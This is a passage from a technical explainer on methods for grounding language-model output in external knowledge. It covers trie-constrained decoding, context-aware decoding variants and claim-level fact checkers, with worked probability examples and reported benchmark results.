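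Under this constraint, a model cannot state a fact that is missing from the knowledge source. If the bridge record lacked the triple for the opening, the trie would permit only "construction began" and "crosses" after "bridge", so a model that would otherwise write "opened" would have to write something else. Luo and colleagues report a real case in which Freebase did not record who played Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

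Longer paths reach more of the graph, which might help with such gaps. But GCR's accuracy on WebQSP fell when paths could have three or four triples, probably because most of the additional paths were irrelevant.

Systems usually handle a missing fact by letting the model produce text outside the trie. ReFactX allows "I don't know", and in GCR the general model can disregard all ten paths. Both options make the system more useful in these cases, but what the user reads is then no longer guaranteed to come from the knowledge source.

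A false fact is harder to deal with. If the record wrongly gave 1934 as the opening year, a trie built from it would stop the model from writing the correct year, whereas a model that only read the record could still write it. Luo and colleagues propose checking facts across several graphs, documents and web pages, but this has to happen before the facts go into the trie.

### When tokens and words don't line up

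The examples so far treat a year as one token, but a real vocabulary may contain "19", "193", "31" and "1931". If the program splits "1931" into "19" and "31" when it builds the trie, it will forbid the token "193", even though "193" followed by "1" gives the same year. A model that would have begun with "193" then has to use a less natural split or generate different text. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can substantially reduce accuracy. It proposes constraints that intervene as little as possible and let the model split permitted text in its own way.

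*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the problem for lists of permitted strings by building the trie from characters. A token is allowed at a given point in the trie if its characters follow a path from there without running past the end of a permitted string. If the permitted strings are the years 1928 and 1931, the model can start with "1", "19", "192", "193", or either whole year, as long as that token is in its vocabulary, but not with "194". The program works out the permitted tokens at every point before decoding starts, so each step needs only a look-up.

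GENRE and ReFactX store tokens in their tries. This is simpler, but each trie works with only one vocabulary. To use ReFactX with a model that splits words differently, a developer has to rebuild the entire index.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking checks whether a token can still lead to permitted text, but not how likely the model is to write that text. Suppose a trie contains the names of two bridges, "North Ferry" and "South Street". The model gives "North" a probability of 0.6 because it would probably continue with "Street", but "North Street" isn't in the trie. After "North", it gives "Ferry" only 0.01. It gives "South" 0.4 and, after "South", it gives "Street" 0.9.

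| Name | Model's own probability | With masking | In proportion to the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Ferry | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| South Street | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.984 |

The model assigns "South Street" 60 times the probability of "North Ferry", but masking makes "North Ferry" the more probable result. After "North", only "Ferry" is permitted, so masking raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. Masking can't reverse the ranking when every permitted answer is a single token, as with the bridge's years, because there is no later step that could leave only an unlikely continuation.

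*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral 8x7B. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. Under a constraint that permitted only 00000 and any five-digit binary string beginning with 1, the model started with 0 about half the time and could then only complete 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the distortion for a model that assigns every string equal probability. The constraint permits 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

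Ideally, a constraint would leave the ratio between any two permitted texts as the model had it, a goal that *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. Park and colleagues show what this requires. Let c be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, would end up with a permitted text. The correct distribution for the next token is then

q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · c(y₁, …, yₜ)

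In the example, c is 0.01 after "North" and 0.9 after "South", which gives the last column of the table. Ordinary masking replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, and there are usually far too many to do this.

Several methods approximate it or get around it:

- Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, generates many texts and lowers its estimate of c wherever it has found a dead end. The estimates eventually become exact, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this can take thousands of samples.
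- *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) lets the model write freely, discards texts that break the rule, and records the failures in a trie so that it doesn't repeat them. This keeps the model's proportions exactly, but in a trial by Özgü and colleagues it still rejected 44–62% of attempts.
- Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, trains a small separate model to predict c from 1,000 texts that the language model wrote freely. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, it came four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, and took at most 25% longer.
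- *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the language model to write well under it.

These methods were developed mainly for the grammars of programming and query languages, and it is unclear how much they would improve decoding with a trie of facts. Beam search already helps in that case. GENRE masks tokens without rescaling the remaining probabilities, so its search compares complete titles by the model's own probabilities. In the example, it would compare 0.006 with 0.36 and choose "South Street", if it kept both branches in the beam. De Cao and colleagues also tried rescaling and found it less effective. GCR's fine-tuning probably helps too, because a model trained on real paths is less likely to start one that isn't in the graph.

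Some results suggest that the distortion can reduce accuracy in practice. Xu and Bouyarmane had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B sort requests into 150 categories. Accuracy was 72.4% when the model answered freely and 63.0% when a trie limited it to the category names. They did not establish what caused the drop. When the model reasoned freely before choosing a category under the constraint, accuracy rose to 73.8%. Even without distortion, constrained decoding would only reproduce the model's own relative probabilities, which may favor a wrong answer.

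### Speed and access

A program has to consult the trie before every token. This normally means following links through memory, which is slow on the specialised chips that run language models. These chips are fast at reading large blocks of adjacent data, so Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, rewrote the trie as a table. They numbered its branching points and stored each one's permitted tokens side by side, along with the branching point each token leads to. The chip could then read the entries for many partial texts at once. A look-up took 0.033 milliseconds, compared with 31.3 milliseconds for a conventional trie in the computer's main memory.

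They used the method at YouTube to restrict a recommendation model to about 20 million recent videos, each identified by a code of eight tokens. This involved no factual text, but the look-up works the same way for any trie. The codes used a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, far fewer than a language model's, but in tests the look-up time hardly changed with vocabularies of up to about 32,000.

ReFactX's disk-based index slowed generation by 1.3% in the paper's test. The test used an older graphics chip that took about 75 milliseconds per token, so the look-ups added nearly one millisecond to each token. On a system that takes 10 milliseconds per token, the same delay would be close to a 10% slowdown.

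Access is a greater obstacle than speed. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that masking requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step, which OpenAI and similar services did not provide. The OpenAI error message quoted earlier shows that outside developers still can't count on getting them. Even if a service reported these probabilities, that would not be enough, because the mask has to be applied before the service picks each token.

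Companies now apply some constraints for developers through the schema features described earlier. A schema can include a list of permitted values, but Xu and Bouyarmane found that these lists have to be short. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 values, and Google's Gemini fails at around 120. Anthropic stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds, which Xu and Bouyarmane estimate allows a few hundred values. A developer could exclude 1934 by limiting an answer to 1928 and 1931, but could not supply 6 million article titles or 800 million facts.

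Constraints of that size require running an open-weight model on the developer's own servers, where widely used serving software such as vLLM supports masking. A commercial model can still write the final answer, as ChatGPT did in GCR, but the constraint then applies only to the open-weight model's text.

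## Decoding that favours text supported by evidence

A trie permits only text listed in advance. Most evidence is ordinary prose, which can support a sentence without containing it word for word, so no such list exists. A soft constraint can still use this evidence by giving more weight to tokens that fit it.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. Some methods train a classifier to score unfinished text, and others look up which words followed similar text in a collection. Many recent methods instead run the same language model twice, on different prompts, and compare the two sets of probabilities. This usually requires no training or collection prepared in advance.

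### A classifier for unfinished text

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, derive the weights from Bayes' rule. Let g mean that a text y is grounded in a piece of knowledge k, which is to say that k supports it. Among the texts that the model might write for the prompt x, the program wants the grounded ones. Their probability is

P(y | x, k, g) = P(y | x, k) · P(g | x, y, k) / P(g | x, k)

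The denominator is the same for every text, so it has no effect on how the texts compare. Whether k supports y does not depend on the prompt, so a classifier that reads only y and k can estimate the second factor. Call its estimate f(y, k). If the prompt already contains the knowledge, the first factor is the language model's ordinary probability, which leaves

P(y | x, k, g) ∝ P(y | x) · f(y, k)

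To use this while the model is writing, the program applies the classifier to the text so far, including each candidate for the next token:

q(yₜ) ∝ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · f(y₁ … yₜ, k)

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge opened in". The model's original probabilities are 0.25 for 1931, 0.60 for 1934 and 0.15 for 1928. A classifier with access to the record gives 0.9 to the text ending in 1931 and 0.1 to each of the others. Multiplying the two numbers for each year gives 0.225, 0.060 and 0.015, and rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

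FUDGE, a method from 2021, tries each of the model's most probable next tokens as a continuation of the text and has a classifier score each result. The classifier has to predict from a fragment whether the evidence will support the finished text, so its training data must include fragments. FUDGE makes these by cutting texts at random points and giving each fragment the label of the whole text, which can produce wrong labels. If the evidence supports the first date in "Construction began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1934" but not the second, the fragment "Construction began in 1928" is labelled "unsupported" even though the evidence supports it.

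Choi and colleagues built a token-by-token detector. In its training data, every token before the first unsupported one is labelled 1, and that token and all later ones are labelled 0. In the example, the label changes only at 1934. Labelling tokens by hand would have taken too long, so they produced the data automatically. For some examples, they paired a good response with an unrelated passage and labelled all of its tokens 0. For others, they cut a response at a random point, had a language model finish it using the wrong passage, and labelled only the new part 0.

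### Looking ahead before choosing a token

FUDGE settles on each token immediately, although a token that looks harmless may lead to an unsupported sentence. KCTS first explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go:

1. Starting from the text so far, the program follows the most promising tokens until it reaches a point it has not explored. A token's search score is the average groundedness found beyond it, plus a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n). Here P is the model's probability for the token, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the point before it, and c is a constant. The bonus favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried.
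2. The program adds the model's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. The detector scores the unfinished text at that point, which is much cheaper than writing it out to the end.
4. The program uses the score to update the averages of all the tokens on the way there.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program writes the token that the search visited most often, and the process starts again.

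Choi and colleagues tested this on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations about topics absent from the training data. Every system received the passage that the human speaker had used, so search errors, which had limited Shuster and colleagues' chatbots, could not affect the results. The systems used Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and a separate evaluator model scored the responses out of 100.

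| System | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, ordinary sampling | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| with FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| with the new detector, no tree search | 87.9 | 70.3 |
| with KCTS (detector and tree search) | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned for the task | 95.2 | 76.4 |

KCTS raised groundedness by 16 points but lowered naturalness by 9. Three people who rated 100 of the responses nevertheless gave KCTS a higher fluency score than the unguided model, 2.92 out of 3 against 2.64, though two of them had co-written the paper. Fine-tuning scored better than KCTS on both automatic measures, but Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid it because of its cost and because it can make a model worse at other tasks.

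KCTS takes a lot of computation, since each round of the search runs both the language model and the detector, and every token takes many rounds. Guiding only the beginning of a response saves time. Guiding the first five tokens raised groundedness to 85.9, and guiding the first 32 produced the 91.8 in the table. This fits the suspicion that early errors lead to later ones.

### Borrowing the next word from similar text

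A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, needs no classifier. A program goes through a large collection of text and stores a vector for the words before each position, together with the token that came next. While the model is writing, the program finds the k stored vectors closest to the current text. The tokens that followed them form a second distribution, which it mixes with the model's own:

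p(yₜ) = λ · p_kNN(yₜ) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(yₜ)

Suppose the program finds ten equally close matches for "The bridge opened in", and the next token is 1931 in seven of them, 1934 in two and 1928 in one. With λ = 0.5, the probability of 1931 rises from 0.25 to 0.475, while 1934 falls from 0.60 to 0.40. This works only if the matches concern the right bridge, because sentences about when other bridges opened look very similar and the program would count their years too.

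In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) point out that kNN-LM needs millions of stored examples and keeps only one token for each. Their method, RAD, stores the model's logits for the whole vocabulary at each position in a small set of correct answers, sometimes as few as ten. At each step it finds stored contexts that resemble the last eight tokens, averages their logits, and adds a fraction of that average to the model's current logits. The gains were small. On a set of Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 68.7 with ordinary decoding, 69.4 with kNN-LM and 69.9 with RAD.

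GRAD, described by Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, reduces the context to a single token. It runs the model over a small collection of questions and answers and builds a graph of token pairs. Whenever token v follows token u, it adds the model's logit for v to the link from u to v. During decoding it looks up the last token written, rescales the weights of its links, and adds them to the model's logits:

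new logits = model's logits + α · rescaled graph weights

With the bridge record as its collection, GRAD would favour both 1928 and 1931 after the word "in", whether the sentence was about the start of construction or the opening. This could help prevent the model from writing 1934, but not from confusing the two dates in the record.

The researchers tested three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On short questions about Wikipedia, Llama 3.2 3B's share of correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4%, and hallucinations fell from 79.1% to 70.5% of its attempted answers. Its refusal rate also rose, from 2.1% to 7.1%. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved much less, from 25.5% to 26.2% correct, while its refusal rate rose from 15.5% to 25.7%.

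It is unclear how much of this comes from facts. The graph for each test came from 100 of that test's own questions and answers, so it could also reflect the usual form of an answer, including the wording of refusals. The best value of α also varied. A value of 1 worked well on the short questions but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's combined score from 57.4 to 41.9 on a set with longer answers.

### Comparing the model with and without the passage

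Context-aware decoding, or CAD, uses the language model itself to measure what a passage contributes. At each step the program runs the model once with the passage and once without it. Let p_ctx be the probabilities with the passage and p_pri those without, where "pri" stands for the model's prior knowledge. In the notation of Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, the rule is

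q(yₜ) ∝ p_ctx(yₜ) · [p_ctx(yₜ) / p_pri(yₜ)]^α

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens that the passage made more likely and below 1 for those it made less likely. The weight α sets how strongly CAD amplifies that change, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the model has read a passage with the correct date but is still influenced by its memory of 1934.

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | p_ctx² / p_pri | CAD, α = 1 |
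|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| 1934 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1928 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The probability of the correct year rises from 0.55 to 0.82. CAD adds no information about the year beyond what the model took from the passage, so it can only amplify a change that the passage already caused.

CAD therefore works best when the passage contradicts the model's memory, and it can make the output worse when the two agree. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) tested both situations with Llama 3 70B. In one set of questions, the passages contained altered answers, which were scored as correct. In the other, the passages agreed with the model.

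| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

The first column measures faithfulness, not factuality. The test had only 500 questions, but CAD's 24-point loss when there was no conflict is too large to be due to chance.

CAD can also affect style. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, used it to generate dialogue with Llama 2 7B. One faithfulness score rose from 86.9 to 90.4, but coherence with the conversation fell from 57.3 to 52.8. Their method, CoDe, mixes the two distributions instead of amplifying their difference, then favours candidate tokens closely related to the supplied text. It scored 90.8 for faithfulness and 57.6 for coherence.

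### Adjusting the strength at each token

Most words in a sentence involve no conflict, so a constant α interferes where it isn't needed. AdaCAD sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_pri and p_ctx, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In the bridge example, α is only about 0.05, so the probability of 1931 rises from 0.55 to about 0.57. Such small adjustments explain why, in the table, AdaCAD did little harm where the passage and memory agreed but helped less than CAD where they conflicted.

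Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, train a small classifier to decide whether to intervene. It predicts conflicts from the model's attention to the passage and to its own output. If it predicts none, the program uses ordinary greedy decoding. With Llama 3 8B, CAD lowered accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 88.6% to 55.8%, while their method lowered it only to 88.0%. On questions with altered passages, agreement with the passage rose from 47.2% to 65.3%.

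CoCoA combines three signals: how far the two distributions differ, how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the top token leads the second when the passage is present. From these it computes a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the formula

q(yₜ) ∝ p_ctx(yₜ)^λ · p_pri(yₜ)^(1−λ)

This formula doesn't explain how CoCoA raised agreement with altered passages by 29 points. With λ = 1 it is ordinary decoding with the passage, and any smaller value moves the probabilities towards those the model gives without the passage. If the model would choose its remembered answer both with and without the passage, no λ in this range can make it choose the passage's answer.

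Jiang and colleagues found a likely reason in the public code, which fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a term that amplifies the passage's effect. Together, these amount to CAD with α = 0.5. When they ran that code on Llama 3 8B, the average score over five question sets fell from 35.4 with ordinary decoding to 23.5. Khandelwal and colleagues reported a rise from 60.4 to 71.7 for the same model on a partly different group of question sets. The prompts and scoring may also have differed, so the code alone may not explain the gap, but CoCoA's published gains warrant caution.

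### Grounded Decoding

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, change what the program compares. CAD takes away the passage and keeps the question, whereas Grounded Decoding takes away the question and keeps the passages. Let p_full be the probabilities given the question, the passages and the text so far, and p_ret those given only the passages and the text so far. The method looks for the distribution q that minimises

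KL(q ‖ p_full) + ρ · KL(q ‖ p_ret)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. The weight ρ determines how much closeness to p_ret matters. The exact solution is a weighted geometric average:

q(yₜ) ∝ p_full(yₜ)^(1−η) · p_ret(yₜ)^η, where η = ρ / (1 + ρ)

Suppose the model has written "The bridge opened in", and p_full is 0.55 for 1931, 0.35 for 1934 and 0.10 for 1928, as before. Without the question, the model is less likely to recall a year from memory and more or less continues the passages, so p_ret might be 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. With η = 0.5, the result is about 0.72, 0.14 and 0.13. An ordinary average would give 1934 a probability of 0.20. The geometric average gives it a lower one because a token needs a reasonable probability in both distributions to score highly.

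The words already written matter here. If the model answered with a bare year, p_ret might favour 1928, because it would be computed without any indication of whether the question concerned the opening or the start of construction. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with passages that describe several people or things.

In the adaptive version, ρ changes at every token:

ρₜ = ρ_max · r · cₜ

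Here cₜ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_full and p_ret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r is a measure of trust based on how well the passages match the question. In a sentence about a novelist born in Trieste in 1947, η was 0.12 at the word "born" but 0.66 at "1947" and 0.64 at "Trieste", so the method acted mostly on the facts. However, like the passage weights in the original RAG, r measures whether the passages are relevant, not whether they are true.

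Shihab and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B with the same passages and prompts, and allowed each method the same amount of tuning. Citation F1 combines citation precision and recall.

| Method | FActScore | Citation F1 | Exact match on short questions | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 71.2 | 47.5 | 41.2 | 12.5 |
| kNN-LM | 72.5 | 48.5 | 41.8 | not given |
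| CAD | 74.5 | 49.8 | 42.1 | 24.1 |
| AdaCAD | 78.1 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 24.5 |
| CoCoA | 79.5 | 54.1 | 45.1 | not given |
| Grounded Decoding, fixed ρ | 81.2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | not given |
| Grounded Decoding, adaptive ρ | 84.5 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 25.0 |

The higher FActScore came mainly from an increase in supported claims, from roughly 17 per biography with plain RAG to roughly 20 with adaptive Grounded Decoding. The average total number of claims fell only slightly, from 24.5 to 23.4.

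Most of the improvement came from the choice of p_ret. When the researchers replaced it with a distribution based on the question alone, FActScore was only 76.5. When they used an ordinary average instead of a geometric one, FActScore was still 82.5. Like CAD, the method takes about twice as long per token as plain RAG because it runs the model twice.

CAD improves every measure in this table, although it sharply lowered scores in Jiang and colleagues' tests. One difference is that Shihab and colleagues tried six values of α from 0.1 to 2 and kept the best, while Jiang and colleagues' main comparison fixed α at 1. CAD may therefore be useful if its strength is tuned carefully, but users need test questions similar to those the system will actually receive to do that.

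### When the passage is wrong

A method that makes a model follow its passages more closely will also make it follow false ones. Suppose a second model correctly remembers 1931 and then reads the travel guide that gives 1934. Jiang and colleagues' general formula makes it easy to compare this model with the first:

q(yₜ) ∝ p_pri(yₜ)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(yₜ)^τ

Setting τ = 0 gives decoding from memory alone, τ = 1 gives ordinary decoding with the passage, and τ = 1 + α gives CAD. The table gives the probability of 1931, then that of 1934.

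| τ | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.39, 0.48 | 0.56, 0.32 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.40 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 0.82, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.57 |

With ordinary greedy decoding, both models answer correctly. The travel guide lowered the second model's probability for 1931 but did not change its answer. CAD amplifies that shift enough to make 1934 the most probable answer. It can therefore introduce an error that the false passage would not have caused on its own.

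To measure this, Jiang and colleagues assembled 6,471 facts and asked each model about them without any passage, using three wordings per fact. This showed which facts the model already knew. They then added true or false passages and tested 400 questions in each of three situations. They also proposed a method of their own, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which can move τ to either side of 1:

- If the model's top token has a higher probability with the passage than without it, τ is 1 + s.
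- Otherwise, τ is 1 − s.

The step size, s, is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For both bridge models, the top probability is lower with the passage (0.55 and 0.50) than without it (0.60), so ARR moves slightly towards memory and 1931 keeps the highest probability.

These are the exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
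|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| Ordinary decoding | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |
| AdaCAD | 51.50 | 3.25 | 48.50 |
| Fixed τ = 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
| Fixed τ = 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| ARR | 75.00 | 33.25 | 76.75 |

Ordinary decoding already fails in almost every case where the passage is false, so CAD can lower accuracy only slightly there. Most of the accuracy it loses is in the other two columns. Part of that loss comes from the form of the answers, which exact match penalises. With strong amplification, Llama 3 8B copied whole sentences where the test expected a name, and Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, as in "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

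Across the four base models in the main test, ARR scored between 15.75 and 33.25 when the passage was false, compared with 1.00 to 5.25 for ordinary decoding. Even at the best score, a false passage led to a wrong answer about two times in three, on questions the model could answer without help. The rule depends on confidence, and a false passage can be just as clear as a true one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ARR does not account for how reliable a source is.

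A simpler method, fixing τ at 0.5, also does well on this model. Averaged over the three situations, it scores 57.5, compared with 61.7 for ARR and 42.9 for ordinary decoding. But on Qwen2.5-7B, fixed values of 0.5 and 0.75 both score below ordinary decoding overall, while ARR scores above it.

ARR can also make ordinary question answering worse. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.35 to 48.38. The chat version of Llama 2 13B lost more when the passage was right than it gained when the passage was wrong, and its average over the three situations fell from 50.2 to 44.2. A developer would therefore need to know how often the retrieved passages are false before deciding whether to use ARR.

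### Evidence from larger and newer models

None of these experiments shows a gain on a current leading model. The tests of Grounded Decoding and ARR used models with at most 13 billion parameters, all released by 2024. Khandelwal and colleagues tested larger models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, but those also date from 2024.

Their results on long answers suggest that a better model can matter more than a better decoding rule. Across five sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an average faithfulness score of 75.9 with ordinary decoding, 76.4 with CAD, 78.3 with AdaCAD and 79.5 with CoCoA. GPT-4o scored 82.3 with ordinary decoding.

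Models trained to follow instructions also make fewer errors for a decoding rule to correct when the passage is right. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B answered 92.5% of questions correctly when given correct passages and ordinary decoding, and ARR lowered this to 86.75%. With false passages, ARR raised the model's score from 0.75% to 24.5%, so decoding rules may still be most useful for resisting false passages.

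With closed models, outside developers rarely have access to the token probabilities that such a test needs. They could run the test on recent open-weight models, where the main obstacle is the extra computation needed to run the model twice for every token.

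## Scoring finished drafts against evidence

A developer can score a finished draft against external knowledge without access to the model's token probabilities. The developer can then use the score to decide whether to withhold the draft, to choose among several drafts, or to train the model that wrote it.

### From a draft to a score

Most checkers work in five steps. Suppose a model has written "Construction of the bridge began in 1928. It opened in 1934."

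1. A language model splits the draft into claims, here one about the start of construction and one about the opening.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so "It opened in 1934" becomes "The bridge opened in 1934".
3. A search retrieves evidence for each claim, such as the official record.
4. A language model or an entailment model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The record supports the first claim but gives 1931 for the opening.
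5. The program combines the verdicts. FActScore takes the share of supported claims, which is 1/2 here. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) has a stricter rule, under which one unfaithful claim flags the whole answer.

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. If the draft says that the bridge "probably" opened in 1934, the claim has to keep that word. Links between facts are harder to keep. "The bridge closed in 1940 because of a flood" could become separate claims about the closure and the flood, and the record might support both even if the flood did not cause the closure. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and preserving their context. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers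 sometimes approve a compound claim when the evidence supports only part of it.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, applies the procedure with web search and has become a standard comparison for later checkers. It also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. According to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one claim can take up to 13 calls: two to make it self-contained and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run them, and one for the verdict.

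*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time and was right in 76% of 100 sampled disagreements. If SAFE and the annotators were always right when they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or about 93%. It would be lower if they sometimes made the same mistake.

### How accurate the checkers are

Later tests were much less favourable to SAFE. Zheng and colleagues ran several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of model-written answers whose claims people had labelled. Their main measure, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by approving everything.

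| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it approved | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 70.7 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 72.2 | 42.1% | 0 |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9% | 3.1 |

(The numbers of searches are averages over this set and a second one.)

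VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, such as opinions. VeriFastScore uses a single trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' system, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds.

In this test, GPT-4.1 alone had a higher macro-F1 than SAFE running on GPT-4.1. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted only claims worded similarly to the annotators' and so covered different claims for each system. Even the best checker approved more than a third of the unsupported claims.

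*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite weakness in VeriScore. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two studies used different claims and different annotators, so a developer can't assume that a checker will err in the same direction on new material.

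Scores also depend heavily on the choice of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed.

### Which step causes the errors

Splitting a draft into claims seems to cause few of the errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 extracted claims found one that misstated the draft and 13 that did not make sense alone. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 segments, but correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across the whole sample.

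*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate search errors from judgement errors. The researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter model 293 claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Some claims about real-world events could also be labelled as having conflicting evidence. The first tests used small collections built from evidence that human annotators had chosen. A single search of these collections found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

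The final verdict was still wrongly "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the model's input contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that verdict for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it reached a different verdict, but automatic safeguards overturned it. For instance, the model reasoned correctly that its evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

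Pavlíček and colleagues then searched the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model run further searches did not restore it. For the Wikipedia claims, the drop occurred on those that the evidence could not settle. The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, which made "not enough information" an easy answer. With all of Wikipedia available, the model had to recognise that relevant passages were still insufficient.

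Both search and judgement therefore limit current checkers, and which matters more depends on how easy the evidence is to find. The researchers developed the system using the same 293 claims, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

### Withholding an answer

The simplest way to use a score is to release only the drafts that pass. If one rejected claim is enough to reject the whole answer, small error rates compound quickly. Suppose a checker approves 36% of false claims, about the rate for EAVer, and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If its errors are independent, an answer with ten true claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An answer with nine true claims and one false one passes with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.36, or about 0.23.

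If half of all answers are flawless and the other half contain one false claim each, the program releases about 41% of them. About 73% of the released answers are flawless, compared with 50% before the check. However, the user receives no answer more than half the time, and 40% of the flawless answers are lost. Rejecting an answer only when several claims fail would save many of the flawless answers but also let more false claims through.

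### Choosing among drafts

A program can avoid some of these refusals by generating several drafts and releasing the one with the best score. In the earlier example where the model had read a passage with the correct date, each draft gave the right opening year, 1931, with probability 0.55. The chance that at least one of four independent drafts is right is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 0.96. A perfect scorer would always choose a correct draft if there was one, so the system would be right about 96% of the time.

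Real drafts are rarely independent. Suppose a search returns the official record half the time and the incorrect travel guide the other half, and all four drafts use the same result. With the record, each draft is right with probability 0.9, and with the travel guide, 0.2. The average is still 0.55, but the chance that at least one draft is right falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.1⁴) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.80

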